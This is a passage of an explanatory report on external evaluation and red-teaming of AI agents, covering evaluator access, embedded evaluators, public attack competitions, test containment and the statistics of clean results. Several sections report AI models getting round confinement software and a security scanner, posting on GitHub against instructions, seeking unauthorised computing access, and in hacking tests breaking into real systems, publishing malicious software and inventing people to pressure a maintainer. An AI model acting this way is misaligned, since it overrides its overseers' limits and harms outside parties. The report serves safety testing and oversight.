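Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. A company could therefore truthfully advertise the best assurance in the industry while its auditors still relied on much of what it told them without being able to verify it. Under the proposal, an audit's conclusions also lapse when the conditions they were based on change. If the retailer gave the refund agent a longer memory, an audit from the previous month might no longer apply.

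### Time before launch

Testers who have every kind of access for only two days won't be able to use most of it. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators' time with a model before release ranged from none to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Testers with little time mostly have to run tests they already have. Charnock and colleagues say that with more time, evaluators can design methods for the particular model, fix errors in their set-up and rerun tests. This can correct mistakes, because a hurried tester may miss a dangerous ability or mistake a fluke for one. IAPS says that Apollo Research, METR and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation all lack the time and model access they need to test rigorously.

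Time matters most for rare faults and slow tasks. Suppose the refund agent makes a serious error in 1 of every 1,000 long customer disputes, and testers can simulate 40 disputes a day. In five business days they run 200 and have about an 18 per cent chance of seeing the error. In 20 business days they run 800, and the chance rises to about 55 per cent. Some faults also appear only after a delay. If the agent goes wrong only when a bank reverses a payment two weeks after the refund, a one-week test with a live bank account cannot find the fault.

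Testers can start sooner if they accept an unfinished model. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, OpenAI said it had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for launch. Early access gives testers time to build their tools, but they need to repeat the important tests on the final version because further training can change the results. They also benefit from access after launch. Charnock and colleagues recommend keeping a tested version available after a newer one replaces it, so that others can check the findings.

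Longer tests cost the developer money because staff have to supervise the testers and a launch may slip. Common terms and a single liaison person would reduce the work, but a competitor may still release something during a month of testing. A developer could set the length of testing according to the stakes, with a few days for a minor update and several weeks for a model with new abilities.

Testers who examine a company's protections have recently had somewhat more time. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring its agents. Later that year, one employee from METR and another from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. According to METR, the testers found new weaknesses in both exercises.

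### Testing before the model is finished

Testing only the finished model, even with unlimited time, would come too late for some failures. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) that tests of the final version could not have caught incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. The company gives three reasons for testing sooner and more broadly.

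Internal use can begin long before release, and a model that works against its developers could use that time to start a rogue deployment or tamper with the training of its successor. Risk also depends on the company's procedures, and a tester who receives only the model cannot tell whether the company's monitors cover all its agents or what staff do when an alarm goes off. Running more outside tests also does not help if the model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested, a problem known as evaluation awareness.

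OpenAI had published some evidence for the first reason two months earlier. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on a problem by itself for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited use inside the company, it also behaved in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not captured.

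In one case, OpenAI asked the model to compete in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post the results only on Slack, the company's messaging service. But the model followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit entries on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Where earlier models had given up, it spent an hour finding a weakness in the software meant to confine it, then posted its entry. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it.

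In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked its first attempt, the model found a way round the scanner and openly wrote in its reasoning trace that this was its purpose. Someone who looked at each action separately might have approved them all.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

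These events support Apollo Research's claim that important failures happen before launch, but they are weaker evidence that outsiders would have prevented those failures. OpenAI's staff had far more access than any tester and still did not predict the failures, which they found by watching the model at work. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything, so a developer should start with limited, monitored use and be ready to pause.

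An embedded evaluator could still have checked the parts that OpenAI judged for itself. One of the "low-severity" incidents was an unjustified attempt to access other employees' computing resources. An independent evaluator might have rated that differently or asked for a larger replay. Apollo Research had an interest in making this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but OpenAI's account supports much of the argument.

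### What embedded evaluators can see

Companies have described embedded access as "employee-level" or "employee-like", which could mean the access given to anyone from a new salesperson to the head of safety. Signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's September open letter were more specific. They asked for the same systems, data, tools and physical spaces that senior staff use for comparable risk assessments, plus candid one-on-one conversations with relevant employees. They excluded sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

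Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. EconoTimes reported that the six METR employees at the company have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic gives some idea of how extensive such access can be.

OpenAI's programme is more limited, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These include unfinished models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with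 staff.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it can see | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected models and training versions, relevant training data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour, and researchers who can explain them | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR | Training versions, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | The first phase covers only that run |
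| Transluce | A handful of models with raw reasoning traces, selected alignment tests, many transcripts, and safety case documents | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internals of models | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work at OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can draw out such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning would notice. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides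 whether to grant it. Transluce will tell the public what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

The limit on what Transluce can publish is serious. The long-running model in OpenAI's July account was internal, and its failures happened during internal use. If Transluce found something similar in December, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee, which will get the full report, but not the public until OpenAI released the model. The people most exposed to an internal model's mistakes may be outsiders, as in the Hugging Face case.

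NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's choice of evaluators and its decision to act without being forced to, but thought the company seemed to be retreating from Altman's pledge. OpenAI presents the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The programme may well meet those commitments, since the accord commits companies to less than Altman offered.

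Early signs from the longest of the pilots are not encouraging. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026), Apollo Research says that OpenAI narrowed the pilot. The limits could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it. The pilot has just begun, and OpenAI may yet widen it. If it doesn't, Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work will be very important, because readers might otherwise take "we found no subversion" to mean Apollo had looked everywhere.

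### More access does not guarantee better evidence

In September 2026, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, responded to the enthusiasm for embedding by arguing that access is not evidence. An evaluator can have a badge, a laptop and a thousand documents and still be unable to support any conclusion. OpenAI, for example, failed to predict how its long-running model would behave, even though nobody had more access than its own staff. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said after Anthropic's announcement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

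Who selects the material often matters more than how much there is. Suppose the retailer wants to show that its refund agent rarely pays the wrong person, and the agent actually does so in 1 per cent of payments. An auditor who draws 300 payments at random has about a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one mistake. If the retailer chooses the payments, even a set of 10,000 may contain no mistakes.

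Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising evaluations around the developer's safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or falsify. It also makes sense to decide access this way. If the claim is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, evaluators need a complete list of internal uses and the freedom to choose which records to read, but they may not need the weights. If the claim is that a model cannot be retrained to do something dangerous, they need fine-tuning access and probably don't need interviews. Apollo also warns that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack resources or their findings have little influence on decisions.

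The Brookings reply does not justify giving testers less access. A company that withholds the records behind a claim cannot reasonably complain that outsiders have no evidence against that claim. But "employee-level access" is a poor goal in itself, and a buyer or lawmaker would learn more from asking which claims the evaluators could and could not test.

### Protecting secrets on both sides

Developers have many ways to protect themselves without denying testers access. Charnock and colleagues borrow several from other industries: accounts that expire automatically, access only to the files a tester's role requires, records of who opened what, and rooms where visitors can read documents but not take them away. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some members of an audit team, or having an AI system summarise it for them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of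 embedded assessments* describes a programme that includes a secure on-site environment. OpenAI also vets the Transluce staff who will work there, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Vetting is reasonable, but a company could use it to exclude its sharpest critics, so evaluators should be free to report any rejections.

Testers also have a duty to keep secrets. Under the policy METR (2026) published in February, even the fact that it is working with a particular developer can be confidential. METR says its rules are mainly meant to prevent leaks in conversation and through its computer systems, and that limiting who knows what also reduces the damage a disloyal employee could do. Small evaluators may struggle to match these protections. A three-person firm that cannot protect a helpful-only model should test it through the developer's systems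 instead of holding a copy.

Testers also need to keep their test questions secret from developers, because the questions lose much of their value once a developer has seen them. If the developer records the security firm's 200 fraudulent e-mails and they end up, even by accident, in the next round of training, the next model may recognise those e-mails without being any better at spotting fraud. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, use "mutual privacy" for the problem of protecting both sides at once. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) likewise argue that secure remote testing has to protect evaluators as well as the developer's model data.

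In a 2026 pilot, Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. One way to run this kind of test is in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. The developer puts in the model, the evaluator puts in the questions, and only the agreed results come out. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools still need to handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate. With current enclaves, for example, all the parties must be online at the same time.

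A developer that cannot see the testers' prompts cannot spot a tester who is misusing the model, or object that a question was ambiguous or the scoring was wrong. The two sides could give a sealed copy of the test to a third party, who would open it only if there was a dispute. Embedded evaluators see far more of the company, but if they work on its devices and in its offices, the company may be able to see what they are looking for.

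## Running the tests

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI organises outside testers to attack its systems. The company chooses a mix of people, decides which versions they will test, writes their instructions, and provides an interface and a standard way to record attempts. Afterwards it turns the findings into tests it can repeat.

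### The procedure in order

OpenAI chooses testers based on what it still needs to learn about a system. For GPT-4 it prioritised natural science, hacking and signs of power-seeking, and for the image generator DALL-E 3, misinformation and bias. Its staff set the first priorities because they have seen the early results, and the outside testers then broaden or refine those priorities. Ahmad and colleagues also suggest varying the testers' professions, education, ages, locations and languages.

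Many red teams draw on a narrow range of expertise. None of the 22 practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* had worked with experts from outside computer science specifically on red-teaming. One pointed out that a model that is safe in any single language can fail when a sentence switches between several. A retailer with many bilingual customers should therefore recruit a bilingual tester.

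The retailer then has to choose which version of the system to test. Testing an early version leaves time to design protections, but some findings will be out of date by launch. Only the live product includes every protection, such as account bans, but by then customers are using it. Whichever version it picks, the retailer should keep the model, the standing instructions, the tools and the returns policy unchanged until the test ends. If engineers change the mail filter during the test, nobody can tell whether later attacks failed because of the filter or because they were bad attacks.

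The testers' instructions describe the system and its known limits, list the most important risks and explain how to report a finding. Testers looking for new risks get an open brief, while those checking a known risk get a defined threat model. Because the wording affects what testers find, Feffer and colleagues recommend disclosing, or at least describing, the instructions when reporting the results. Readers also need to know what the attackers were trying to do in order to interpret a success rate.

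The interface affects what testers look for. A programming interface lets them send thousands of prompts, while the ordinary product shows them what a user would experience. A special testing platform can display several answers to one prompt side by side. The retailer's fraud specialists should e-mail the refund agent, as a fraudster would, but an engineer automating the attacks needs the programming interface.

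All testers record their attempts in the same form. At OpenAI, a record usually includes the prompt and response, the type of harm, a severity rating and the reasons for that rating. For an agent, the record should also include every tool call, because the agent may write a harmless reply while it sends the money elsewhere. Testers should also log failed attempts. Otherwise the retailer will know that 6 e-mails worked but not whether the testers sent 60 or 6,000.

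Before turning a finding into a test, the developer has to decide whether the behaviour is wrong, and sometimes no policy covers it. Testers found that GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice when answering. OpenAI responded with safeguards and a test that detects departures from the approved voices. For DALL-E 3, it had GPT-4 write more prompts like the testers' and checked automatically whether the system refused or rewrote the harmful ones. The retailer could likewise turn one successful e-mail into 50, with different names, amounts and languages, and run them whenever the agent changes.

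Ahmad and colleagues concede that all this takes a lot of staff time and money, and that smaller organisations may not manage it at scale. They also warn that outside experts who see a new model early may gain an unfair advantage over their rivals in research or business.

### The 2025 agent competition

An organiser can let anyone attack a system instead of inviting a few experts. At DEF CON in 2023, the public attacked chatbots. Two years later, Gray Swan, an AI security company, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a much larger contest in which participants attacked AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results.

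From 8 March to 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios. In one scenario, the agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and the attacker had to obtain another patient's file. In another, the attacker had to get a sales agent to charge ten times the legal price for insulin. The organisers hid the models' names, added new scenarios each week and offered $171,800 in prizes. Automated judges ruled on each submission, and experts from the institute were available for appeals.

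Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. They succeeded against every model on every kind of behaviour tested. Prompt injections succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions, compared with 5.7 per cent for attacks typed directly to the agent. (Only 3.4 per cent of individual attempts succeeded, presumably because a session could include many attempts.) For forbidden actions, the session rates were 36.8 and 4.2 per cent. This makes the mailbox the first place for the retailer to test.

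Many attacks that worked on one model also worked on others. Those that beat the more robust models were especially likely to transfer, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. One attack, with only the request changed, worked on 58 per cent of behaviours with one Google model and 33 per cent with models from Cohere and Meta. More capable models were not consistently harder to break.

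The organisers then built a test set from 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran it on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. The models broke their rules on 20 to 60 per cent of behaviours when tested with one attack per behaviour, and most approached 100 per cent with ten. These figures show what an attacker with a library of proven attacks could do, and a newcomer would succeed much less often. The organisers planned to keep the leaderboard private so that developers could not tune their models to the known attacks.

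A follow-up contest also required that the agent's final reply not reveal the attack. In that contest, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn, because the contestants could see the whole conversation before planting their instructions and real attackers usually cannot.

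The follow-up also measured how often attacks that worked on one model worked on others. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time, while none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Opus 4.5. A retailer that wants to reuse somebody else's attacks should therefore ask for ones that worked on strong models. It should also run each attack several times, because many failed when the organisers repeated them on the same model.

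The models in both contests are now old, so their scores are little help to a buyer today. The pattern of transfer is more likely to hold, since it appeared in both contests, which used different models.

### Experts, crowds and automated attackers

An automated attacker is a script or language model that writes attacks, often reads the replies and tries again. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, compared automated and manual attacks on the same 30 challenges. The data covered 400 days on Crucible, a free platform where 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts to extract secrets from protected language models. Users solved 69.5 per cent of the challenges on which they used any automation and 47.6 per cent of those they attacked only by hand. Automated sessions averaged about 470 attempts, compared with 8 for manual sessions. Successful manual attacks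 were quicker, taking a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for successful automated ones.

Two cases illustrate the difference. One automated session failed 613 times before it read a hidden database table, continuing long after most people would have given up. On another challenge, a person presented the request as a guessing game and got the secret within 12 attempts.

The users chose their own methods, so the gap does not measure the effect of automation alone. People who can write an attack script may be better attackers. Users also have little reason to automate a challenge they can solve by hand in five minutes, which makes automation look slower than it is. Mulla and colleagues recommend that people devise the attacks and then use machines to try variations. This is sensible, but their figures do not directly support it. Users who mixed the two methods solved 63.1 per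 cent of challenges, compared with 76.9 per cent for pure automation, perhaps because people mixed methods mainly when they were stuck.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) gives further reasons for caution when comparing human and automated attackers. Open contests attract many beginners, who lower the human average. Counting the attempts before the first success also puts automated attackers at an unfair disadvantage, because they can make extra attempts so easily.

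The main weakness of automated red-teaming has been its lack of novelty. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) reported that automated attackers tended to repeat known strategies or find new ones that didn't work. OpenAI trained an attacker that was rewarded for differing from its past attempts as well as for succeeding. Feffer and colleagues achieved higher success rates when they replaced their small attacking model with a leading one, though they did not measure whether the attacks were more original. A practitioner in *Organization Matters* argued that experts still have to supply the first examples in any field where the tools have none to learn from.

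Crowds can produce original attacks cheaply. The 2025 competition paid less than $3 in prize money for each successful attack, not counting the cost of staff, computing and judging. But a few people produce many of the useful attacks. In the follow-up contest, one participant wrote a family of near-identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on 9 models.

| | Invited experts | Open competition | Automated attacker |
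|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Deep in their own fields | Broad but uneven, because people choose their targets | Thousands of variations on the themes it starts with |
| Cost | High for each attempt | Low prize money for each success, but costly to organise and judge | Some set-up, then very little for each attempt |
| Novelty | High, especially in specialist fields | High, mostly from a few skilled people | Lower, but probably rising as models improve |
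| Repeatability | Low unless they keep full records | Low for the event, high for the attacks it saves | High if somebody saves the version, instructions and settings |

The retailer can run a first test with a few people who know fraud and customer service, rather than a crowd, and then automate variations on whatever they find.

### Disturbing material and dangerous outputs

Some testers spend their days trying to get violent or hateful material out of a model. Like content moderators, they read such material, but they also have to play the part of someone who wants it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that playing this part carries its own risks, and cites reports of nightmares, guilt, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Testers in a study by Anthropic, however, felt positive about the work. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical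 problem* (2024) found little research on the psychological effects.

Pendse and colleagues propose protecting red-teamers from distress with practices borrowed from other professions. After a performance, some actors step out of the role and talk about it with colleagues. Red-teamers could similarly use a separate account or alias for attacks, then hold a debriefing about how the session felt as well as what worked. Conflict photographers limit their exposure to disturbing images when they notice personal warning signs, such as heavier drinking. Managers can vary assignments, as some do for social workers. They can also warn testers in advance, let them refuse topics and make sure they take breaks. Since confidentiality agreements can leave testers unsure whom they may talk to, the contract should state that they can discuss their own distress. They argue from analogy and do not test these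 measures on red-teamers, but most of the measures cost very little.

Automation reduces this exposure, but Feffer and colleagues still had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed the output of their automated attacks. The refund agent should produce milder material, but a tester who spends three days pretending to be a suicidal customer may still need a break.

A successful attack can also produce dangerous material, such as instructions for making a poison, and the attack itself may be useful to criminals. Ahmad and colleagues recommend strictly controlling who sees such findings and disclosing them responsibly to those who can fix the flaws. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open ones, and gave the full data to the British and US government institutes. They published only 95 attacks, all of which had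 worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models, so most outsiders cannot check the rest.

### Containing the test

Testing an agent can harm people who are not involved in the test. On 4 August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed two cases, separate from the Hugging Face break-in, in which its models had gone beyond the intended limits of outside hacking tests. Both tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into simulated computers and retrieve hidden data.

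For one of the tests, AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2 of them and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who refused to approve it. AISI has found no resulting harm.

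The set-up had several faults. AISI had told the agents which networks they could attack, but not what they were allowed to do on the internet. Mistakes in some task descriptions led agents to believe they could not succeed within the rules. AISI also had no monitor built to watch the exercise as it ran. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but general security monitoring did not pick up unusual data transfers until 28 July. Staff then contained the activity within about an hour.

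The other test took place at Irregular, a security company that tests models for several developers. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. The fictional target had the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise.

Anthropic had found similar failures in tests with Irregular a few days earlier. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In one run, a model published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. The earliest incident dated from April, and the two organisations Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding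 with Irregular over internet access, and acknowledged that either company could have caught it by checking the connections or reading the logs more thoroughly.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* helps explain why nobody did. Developers typically want results within 48 to 72 hours. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks the model is supposed to make. Irregular also traces the issue to a single test scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of three different scenarios.

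Anthropic's newest model stopped when it identified its target as real, while an older one carried on. This is encouraging, but Anthropic warns against concluding much from three incidents. AISI draws the safer conclusion that containment should not depend on the model's compliance. Telling an agent that it has no internet access does not disconnect it, and if the statement is false, it gives the agent a reason to treat real websites as simulated.

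The organisations announced these changes:

- AISI will require a justification for internet access in each test, limit which parts of the network agents can reach, watch tests as they run, and check that agents can solve the task by the intended route.
- Irregular disabled the affected test and added safeguards. It is expanding human review of what models do, setting up a team to challenge its own assumptions about containment, and planning to check fictional names again before each run.
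- Anthropic will monitor test transcripts more continuously and check its suppliers more rigorously.
- OpenAI promised to review how it approves internet access and lowered safeguards in outside tests, and how it and its testers agree on isolation, monitoring, stop conditions and the reporting of incidents.

OpenAI committed only to a review, whereas AISI named specific controls. All these measures will make tests slower or less realistic. That seems justified for dangerous hacking tests, because the people at risk never agreed to take part.

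### A two-week plan for the refund agent

The retailer can contain the test by preventing real payments and e-mails from leaving it. The testers attack a copy of the refund agent that has invented customers, a payment system that records refunds without sending them, and no connection to the internet or the real mailbox. Every address in the test belongs to the retailer or to a domain reserved for testing. Before the attacks begin, the security engineer tries to send an e-mail and a payment out of the copy and confirms that both fail.

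The team has eight people: a test lead from outside the group that built the agent, two fraud specialists, a security engineer, a support clerk, two paid customers and a reviewer who makes no attacks. At least one of the customers should often write in a language other than English. The fraud specialists are given the precise claim about redirected refunds to test. The clerk and the customers get an open brief, which includes looking for honest people whom the agent wrongly turns down.

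| Working days | Work | Hours | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Freeze the version, build and check the sealed copy, write the instructions and brief the testers | Lead 16, engineer 16, reviewer 4 | A record of the version, a signed containment check and the instructions |
| 3–5 | Attack by hand while the engineer watches the logs | Fraud specialists 36, lead 18, clerk 12, customers 12, engineer 12 | A log of every attempt and about 30 promising attacks |
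| 6–7 | Automate variations, using 300 simulated fraudsters with up to 20 e-mails each | Engineer 16, lead 8, one fraud specialist 8 | Up to 6,000 e-mails, with the replies and payment records |
| 8 | Check apparent successes against the payment records, and a sample of failures | Reviewer 8, the other fraud specialist 8, clerk 4 | A list of confirmed faults, including wrongly refused refunds |
| 9 | Repeat the confirmed attacks and turn them into tests | Engineer 8, lead 8 | A set of fraudulent and honest e-mails to run after every change |
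| 10 | Write the report, debrief the testers, close the accounts and lock away the working attacks | Lead 8, reviewer 4, engineer 4, fraud specialists 4, clerk 2, customers 2 | A report for the person who decides about the launch |

The automated attacks run only while somebody is watching. The lead and the engineer can each stop the test without asking permission, and they must stop it if any message or payment leaves the copy. If a tester finds a fault that already affects real customers, the lead discloses it that day instead of saving it for the report.

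The plan takes 218 hours. At an average of $100 an hour, it costs about $21,800, plus computing. The retailer hopes to do without a clerk who costs $3,000 a month, and $21,800 would keep that clerk for a little over seven months. A retailer that expects to replace the agent by spring might sensibly keep the clerk and run a smaller test.

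## Turning attempts into evidence

Suppose the two-week test of the refund agent produces one confirmed fraud, in which an e-mail got the agent to send $300 to a card not authorised for the account. This proves the fault exists, and the engineers can start repairing it immediately. But the retailer doesn't know whether the trick works once in 20 tries or once in 20,000, so it can't yet decide whether it needs the clerk.

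### What a clean result proves

Suppose instead that testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. The true success rate may be zero, or it may be low enough for all 300 attempts to fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance is 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent, and lower when p is higher. Statisticians call that 1 per cent rate the upper 95 per cent bound. The "rule of three" gives nearly the same bound by dividing 3 by the number of attempts.

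Whether a bound of 1 per cent is good enough depends on what the testers counted as an attempt. The retailer set its 2 per cent limit for a fraudster who sends 20 e-mails. If each of the 300 attempts was a simulated fraudster who sent all 20, the result supports the claim. If each was a single e-mail, the bound is 1 per cent per e-mail, and a fraudster who sends 20 could succeed with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent.

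Even a much lower rate can be expensive. If each e-mail has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, a test of 300 e-mails will produce no successes about 74 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 e-mails, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Just 50 fraudsters would send that many, and the retailer expects 500 fraudsters a month. Those 500 would get about ten payments between them, at a cost of $3,000, the same as the clerk.

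Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to published test sets. AdvBench has 520 prompts. A model that gives harmful answers to 1 per cent of such prompts has only a 0.5 per cent chance of giving none across all 520, but at a rate of 0.1 per cent the chance is 59 per cent. Testers would need 2,995 prompts to reduce that chance to 5 per cent, more than the 2,100 in the largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed. For the same 5 per cent chance at a rate of 1 in 100,000, they would need about 300,000.

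Kaur still sees some value in such tests. For common harms, a clean result can be stronger evidence than a failure. Suppose a model's harm rate is either 1 per cent or half that. A clean run of 520 prompts shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. A run with one harmful answer also favours the lower rate, by a factor of about 7, because a model with the higher rate would give about five on average.

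For very rare harms, Kaur recommends that developers admit that clean results from a test of any feasible size cannot certify safety, and say what other evidence they rely on. If the retailer fears that its agent might one day send a stranger the whole customer list, removing the agent's access to the list is better than running a bigger test.

### When attempts are not independent

These calculations assume that the outcome of one attempt does not affect the chances of another. Red-teaming often breaks this assumption.

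In the retailer's plan, an engineer turns about 30 promising attacks into 300 simulated fraudsters by making ten variations on each. Variations on the same attack tend to succeed or fail together, so the standard correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variations on each attack and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With a correlation of 0.1, the 300 fraudsters count as about 158 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1 to 1.9 per cent. With a correlation of 0.5, they count as about 55, and the bound exceeds 5 per cent.

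Kaur calls this correction an approximation and prefers a statistical model that includes the clustering directly. With either method, the retailer cannot estimate the correlation from a test in which every attack failed, so it would have to assume a value or take one from an earlier test.

Skilled attackers also adapt. If a fraud specialist sends 100 messages and bases each one on the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, and warns that counting it as 100 is the most likely way for an evaluator to exaggerate the evidence. But one campaign can be strong evidence. Suppose the specialist would break a badly protected agent 90 per cent of the time and a well-protected one 10 per cent of the time. If the specialist fails, that multiplies the odds that the agent is well protected by nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to shift the odds as much between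 a harm rate of 0.1 per cent and one of 0.05 per cent. If the specialist would break even the well-protected agent 85 per cent of the time, failure multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

Testers can estimate the 90 per cent figure with a positive control, a system they know has the fault. The retailer's engineer could switch off the check on refund destinations in one copy of the agent and see how often the specialists exploit the fault. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

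Two very different faults can also produce the same average. A success rate of 0.1 per cent may mean that every fraudulent e-mail has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, so repeated attempts make success more likely. Or it may mean that one wording in 1,000 works every time. In that case, a fraudster gains nothing by resending a wording that fails, but one who finds the wording that works can use it or sell it until the retailer notices. Testers can tell these faults apart by repeating each attack several times and reporting the results for each.

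Finally, a bound applies only to attempts like those in the test. To estimate how often ordinary users will encounter a fault, a developer needs ordinary traffic. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking describes taking users' conversations with an earlier model, removing identifying details, and having the newer model write its own final reply. OpenAI cautions that traffic changes over time and that such conversations are hard to reconstruct faithfully. The retailer could replay last month's e-mails in the same way to see how the agent treats honest customers, but this would not show what fraudsters will try once they hear about the agent.

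### Judges that make mistakes

People can read a few hundred replies, but a test with 10,000 attempts usually needs an automated judge. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 succeeded, and the judge catches 90 per cent of successes but wrongly flags 2 per cent of failures. It finds 45 of the 50 and adds 199 false alarms from the other 9,950. Of the 244 attempts it flags, only 18 per cent succeeded. The retailer would report a success rate of 2.4 per cent when the true rate is 0.5 per cent.

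*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula. The expected measured rate is the judge's detection rate times the true success rate, plus its false-alarm rate times the true failure rate. The retailer can solve this for the true success rate, which is (2.44 − 2) ÷ (90 − 2), or 0.5 per cent. But the answer is very sensitive to the judge's error rates. If the false-alarm rate were 1.5 per cent, the same 244 flags would imply a true success rate of about 1.1 per cent, and if it were 2.4 per cent, about 0.05 per cent.

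When faults are rare, having a person check every flag is safer. At two minutes each, 244 flags take about eight hours. This still misses the five real successes among the 9,756 unflagged attempts, and a random sample of 200 of those has only about a 10 per cent chance of including one. The retailer can find them by searching its payment log for every refund to an unauthorised destination, but testers looking for hate speech or dangerous advice have no such log.

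### When success rates can be compared

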